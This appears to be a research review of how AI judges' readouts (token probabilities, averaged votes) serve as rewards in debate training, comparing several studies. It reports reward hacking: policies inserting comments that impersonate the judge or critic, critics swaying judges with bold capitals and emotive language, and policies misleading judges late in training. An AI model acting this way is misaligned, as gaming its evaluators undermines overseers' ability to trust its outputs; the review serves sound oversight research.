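Applying the second formula to repeated votes from one judge can reverse the ranking of answers. If the judge approves an answer with probability p, the standard deviation of a vote is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting this from p gives a score of −0.20 at p = 0.10 but 0 at p = 0, so an answer the judge always rejects beats one it approves 10% of the time. The score falls as p rises from 0 to about 0.15. The penalty also adds no information, because the standard deviation depends only on p.

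Early stopping can preserve a good policy if the developer knows when to stop. The developer can't tell this from the training reward, which kept rising in nearly all of these collapses. Stopping after a fixed number of steps is also risky, because the collapses came after anywhere from 50 to several hundred steps. A developer needs a separate measure of quality, such as a few hundred answers checked by experts or a program.

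A second AI judge may not be enough to detect that a policy is misleading the first. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the second judge's score, called the gold score, rose fastest late in training, after the policies had probably learned to mislead the judges. A developer relying on that score would have kept training and chosen one of the most deceptive versions of the policy. Reading a sample of the outputs revealed the problem immediately.

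Correcting a judge's mistaken beliefs requires changing what the judge knows or sees. Zhou had more success with a reward designed to keep the displayed answer from anchoring the judge's assessment. With this reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers during training. The judge's ability still limits this method, and would still do so if the judge also heard an opponent's criticism in a debate.

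## Which readouts have debate experiments used, and what did they find?

Debate training has worked with two kinds of reward, answer-token probabilities and averaged votes. In both cases, a model trained with the same judge and readout but no opponent did worse. This suggests that the opponent mattered more than the readout. In the only direct comparison of reward scales in debate training, plain probability narrowly beat log-probability and log-odds.

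### How opponents share the judge's number

In debate, two models, usually copies of the policy, argue before a judge. Either each model defends a different answer to a question, or a proposer writes a solution and a critic attacks it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models this way in 2018, because a judge who would miss a flaw in a long solution may recognize it once an opponent points it out.

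The judge's readout determines the reward for both sides. If the proposer gets r, the critic usually gets 1 − r. Suppose the judge gives a correct solution 0.80 after reading the critic's objection, but only 0.60 when the same objection is in bold capitals. The critic gains 0.20 and the proposer loses 0.20, although the solution hasn't changed, so training teaches the critic to write in bold capitals.

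A bias that neither side can influence does less harm. If the judge lowered every proposer's score by 0.20, an algorithm with a separate baseline for each role would cancel the shift. But if the bias is so strong that the critic always wins, every solution gets a reward near 0 and the proposer has little to learn from.

The scale also determines whether the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain equals the other's loss. The game is zero-sum with plain probability or log-odds, but not with log-probability. If r rises from 0.50 to 0.90 under log-probability, the proposer gains 0.59 while the critic loses 1.61. Their combined reward is highest at r = 0.50, which gives the debaters a shared incentive to keep the judge undecided.

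### Debaters' names as verdict tokens

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used difficult multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Anthropic (2023) earlier trained debaters and their judge together, but according to Arnesen and colleagues this work showed no significant gain in the judge's accuracy.

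Arnesen and colleagues wanted calibrated probabilities because they planned to use the judge's confidence as well as its verdict. Their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, stated overconfident probabilities. It also sided with a model arguing alone 72% of the time, although that model defended the right answer only half the time. The researchers therefore finetuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debates and 760 one-sided arguments that people had judged. Each label contained the person's verdict and confidence, and about 10% of the verdicts were wrong.

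The finetuned judge learned to write its confidence as a number, but the probabilities of the tokens for the debaters' names were better calibrated. These probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 before finetuning and were more spread out afterwards. The training loss may explain the difference in calibration. If finetuning used the standard cross-entropy loss, a proper scoring rule, the judge would minimize its loss on the names by matching how often people chose each side in similar debates. The written number was only trained to imitate the confidence that people reported.

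The debaters were Llama3-8B models trained with a version of DPO that uses soft labels. At each turn, the debater in training wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score C was the judge's confidence in that side at the end of the debate, averaged over the branches that contained the speech. For two speeches with scores C₀ and C₁, the target preference was

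σ(γ(C₀ − C₁)),

where γ was 7 for debate. Scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 0.80. As with other soft labels, an overconfident judge would change this target even if it ranked every pair of speeches correctly.

### Probability against log-probability and log-odds

Arnesen and colleagues also replaced C in this formula with its logarithm or its log-odds. They ran one round of DPO with each of the three versions and chose γ so that the preferred speeches received the same total weight each time. The test therefore mostly separates the effect of the reward scale's shape from the effect of the training signal's strength. The table shows how often debaters trained on each alternative won.

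| Reward | Against the model before DPO (%) | Against ordinary DPO with hard labels (%) | Against the probability reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 79 | 67 | 41 |
| Log-odds | 76 | 71 | 42 |

All three soft rewards clearly beat hard labels, and the differences among them were smaller. Plain probability won 58 to 59% of its debates against the other two.

These are win rates, so they don't show which reward led to the most accurate verdicts. A debater that had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would also win more often. Log-probability did better in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, where the judge's average probability for the starting policy's answers was only about 0.3. In a debate, the two sides' probabilities add up to 1 and so average 0.5, so there is less reason to magnify differences between low probabilities, as log-probability does. This could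 explain the different results, but neither study tested it.

### Debate training against consultancy

Arnesen and colleagues used plain probability as the readout, rewarding debaters only with the judge's confidence in their side. They ran two rounds of training and tested the debaters on 433 questions. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters before DPO, even though neither the debaters nor the judge had trained on correct answers.

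The comparison was consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. The consultants trained against the same judge, also with its probability as the reward. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before DPO and about half the time afterwards, but its accuracy showed no clear trend.

The consultants' habits suggest why. By the end of training, their speeches contained 70% fewer quoted words than at the start, though this change was barely significant. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from the first. The debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. When GPT-4o, without finetuning, judged the same models, the debaters' win rates correlated at 0.98 with those from the original judge. The correlation for the consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks specific to the original judge.

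The 36% figure also shows that the judge was not fully calibrated. Consultants defended the right answer half the time, so a calibrated judge's probabilities for their side should have averaged about 0.5. Arnesen and colleagues suspect the judge was too sceptical because it was trained on arguments by people and GPT-4 rather than by a smaller Llama model.

Averaging the judge's probabilities from two separate consultancies, one for each answer, improved its accuracy without further training. Averaged over the training checkpoints, accuracy rose from 68% in single consultancy to 72%. Suppose the judge gives the right answer 0.70 after hearing the consultant who argues for it, and gives the wrong answer 0.60 after hearing the other consultant. Taken separately, the first verdict is right and the second is wrong. Averaging 0.70 with 1 − 0.60 gives the right answer 0.55, which cancels out the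 judge's general tendency to agree with the consultant it hears.

Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together raised accuracy to 75%, close to the 77% for debate. Debates with one speech per side, which left no room for replies, were as useful to the judge as debates with two. So most of debate's advantage over single consultancy seems to come from the judge hearing both sides, and little from rebuttal.

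### Single-token probabilities to avoid ties

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, used best-of-N as a low-compute substitute for debate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The main judge, the open model Qwen3.6-35B, was asked whether the solution was correct and answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. The readout was the normalized probability of "yes". The researchers calculated how often best-of-N would select a correct solution, with and without also selecting the most damaging critique.

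They chose token probabilities because sampled verdicts would produce too many ties. With eight votes, a solution judged on its own can get only nine different scores, so many of the 50 solutions would get the same score. Sampling would also take more compute, since eight votes on each of the 50,000 full exchanges would require 400,000 verdicts per question.

The study covered 28 questions, which included programming problems, formal proofs in the language Lean, and visual puzzles. On programming problems, selecting solutions directly for the judge's approval raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. With a critic, selection improved accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved it further. On Lean proofs, a critic also improved accuracy, but a rebuttal hurt it. Selecting the most damaging critique barely changed overall accuracy on any of the three kinds of task.

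A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the harshest critique usually added little. The score depends on which critique the judge happens to read, and averaging removes some of that randomness, much as averaging over chains of thought does.

One programming example shows how large this dependence can be. A wrong program used a simple formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. One critic tested a centre point with two neighbours and calculated 6, which matched the formula, and the judge gave the program a probability of 0.59. Another critic calculated 4 for the same case, and the judge's probability fell to 0.0. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct value is 5 (one step to the first neighbour, then four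 on average to reach the other). The second critic was right that the formula fails, but its calculation was wrong. The judge had to answer in a single token, with no room to check the calculation.

### What the reasoning-judge check shows

Arcadia Alignment repeated the programming experiment with a judge that reasoned before its verdict. Token probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1 after reasoning, so the researchers sampled the judge eight times and used the share of favourable verdicts. The results for critics and rebuttals barely changed. The only considerable difference was higher accuracy when the judge saw just the solution.

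The check shows that the programming results don't depend on a judge that answers in one token. It can't show whether votes are better than token probabilities, because the judge's reasoning and the readout changed together. The judge may have become better at spotting errors, or ties and sampling noise may have weakened the selection. Strong selection for the original judge's approval had lowered accuracy, so weaker selection could have raised it even if the judge were no better. Sampling eight verdicts from the judge that doesn't reason would test the readout separately.

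### The average of eight votes as a reward

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. This model played both the proposer and the critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. It reasoned and voted eight times on each exchange, so a solution with six favourable votes earned the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

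In a single-player baseline, the proposer trained without a critic, against the same judge with the same eight votes. Another run replaced the judge with an answer key to give an approximate upper bound. The table shows peak accuracy on problems held out from training.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6 |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7 |
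| Answer key | 1 | 77.3 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

They consider the results after the peak more important. In the baseline, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. This matters on tasks where the developer has no answer key to use in deciding when to stop.

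The measure of reward hacking was the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance. It is less sensitive than accuracy to the share of solutions that are correct. The correlation fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

Averaging eight votes didn't prevent reward hacking. The baseline policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. If an impersonating comment persuades the judge in every run, the average of eight votes is the same as a single vote.

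The two setups differed in more than the critic. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. The proposer therefore trained less at each step, which could have delayed reward hacking. Slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, but a baseline with the same learning rate and amount of proposer data would have made the comparison cleaner.

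### Weaker judges and pairwise verdicts

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its chain of thought and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy then hacked the judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal after the critic slowed it further. With both, accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the standard judge and only a critic. This experiment changed the judge's reasoning but kept the vote average, so it separates their effects better than Arcadia Alignment's check does. It suggests that a judge's reasoning affects how long its votes remain a useful reward.

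Pairwise verdicts did worse than separate scores. In a preliminary experiment without a critic, the judge compared two solutions, and the winner earned 1 and the loser 0. The policy hacked this reward faster than a baseline with the same total number of judgments, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Switching to comparisons also replaced a graded reward with a binary one, so either change could have contributed.

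### Critics that win too often

In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess. This made training stable, though with 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate. They think judge hacking is the likely default in debate training without such limits. However, a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error.

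The critic's instructions were a weaker safeguard. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but doing so helped the proposer win and lowered the critic's reward. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded and behaved the same way as one told to present the strongest case against the solution.

Averaging votes may have encouraged the critic to complain about ambiguities in the wording of problems. These complaints sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. A complaint that changes two of eight votes earns the critic 0.25 under the average and nothing under a majority rule. A majority rule would remove that incentive, but it would also give a solution with five favourable votes the same reward as one with eight.

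Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge. That experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier maths problems, most of which the model could already solve. The judge chose among three verdicts, and the proposer's and critic's rewards summed to zero. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the proposer's accuracy kept rising.

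As with random errors in a verdict, training depends on the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions. In an invented example, the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts 30% and 10%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 20, but correct solutions still earn more on average. This experiment subtracted each role's average reward within a group, which cancels the overall drop in acceptance.

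A falling rate of correct verdicts therefore doesn't always mean the proposer is getting worse. The two experiments differed in their models, problems, judges and debate rules as well as their readouts, so comparing them can't show whether averaging votes protected Kenton and colleagues' judge.

### When a critic improves the judge's verdict

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested which judges benefit from a critic but did not train a policy. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles, and the critic could agree with the solution. The readout was a single verdict of correct or incorrect. They scored verdicts by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

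Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the three gains fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update that adds maths problems, found gains in five of eight pairings.

Pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. gpt-oss-20B was the judge in one of the failed pairings. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, it had done its own checking 67 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31% of the time with one. Changing the readout would not make such a judge check the critic's claims.

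In a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a reader objected that macro-F1 may favour debate because balanced verdicts score higher on it. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that approves 50% of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that approves 90% at random has about 0.40. Consultancy tends to make judges approve more, so some of the gain could come from more balanced verdicts alone. But in the three successful pairings, debate cut wrong approvals by 7.3 to 10.0 points while wrong rejections stayed about the same. A judge that simply approved less often would also have rejected more correct solutions.

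In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with an answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions well when it acted as the judge, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the fixed judge of the right verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy, or its verdicts too hard to change.

Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and that further speeches barely changed the verdicts. One critique may therefore be enough for labelling fixed answers, though they caution that later speeches could still help in training.

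### Probabilities as moves in the game

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim where it thinks the estimator is most wrong and breaks that one down further. This repeats until a claim is simple enough for a trusted checker to settle. The design is meant to stop a dishonest prover from hiding a flaw among claims that are hard to refute.

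Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, an estimator and a prover, on questions about long texts. They trained the estimator to minimize the Brier score of its probabilities, and trained the prover with GRPO on a reward that encouraged it to expose poor estimates and reach correct answers. Larger language models acted as the checker and settled the final claims by majority vote.

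Neither player learned reliably. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimates were all near 0.5. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 avoids large penalties but gives the prover almost no information about which claim to pick.

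The experiment also recorded a Brier score of zero, the score for a perfect estimate, when an untrained estimator failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou recognized that this made the baseline look better than it was. Using the same rule in a training reward would favour invalid output.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the models were small, they often broke a claim into parts that had little to do with it, and the checker's verdicts were noisy. Even a proper scoring rule can't help an estimator that can't tell whether the claims are true.

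### The readouts compared

The table lists each experiment's readout and the main obstacle to crediting its results to that readout.

| Experiment | Judge's readout | How the researchers used it | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Probability of a debater's name | DPO training | The training judge also decided the win rates for the three scales |
| Arcadia Alignment, main study | Probability of "yes", no reasoning | Best-of-N | No training, so no habits could spread across questions |
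| Arcadia Alignment, check | Share of eight votes, after reasoning | Best-of-N | Reasoning and readout changed together |
| Kenton and colleagues | Share of eight votes, after reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Debate had a lower learning rate than the baseline |
| Concurrent maths experiment | Three-way verdict | Reinforcement learning | The starting policy could already solve most problems |
| Elasky and colleagues | Single verdict | Labelling fixed answers | More capable models also made up the successful pairings |
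| Guan and Hou | Estimator's probability for each claim | Training both players | Small models and a noisy checker |

The gains from token probabilities and from votes aren't directly comparable. Arnesen and colleagues' 4-point gain is in how often the judge picked the right answer from two assigned ones, while Kenton and colleagues' 2.1-point gain is in how often the policy solved a maths problem on its own. Arnesen's debaters could also read a story that the judge couldn't, so quoting it gave the judge new evidence. Kenton's judge could see the whole problem and needed help with the reasoning.
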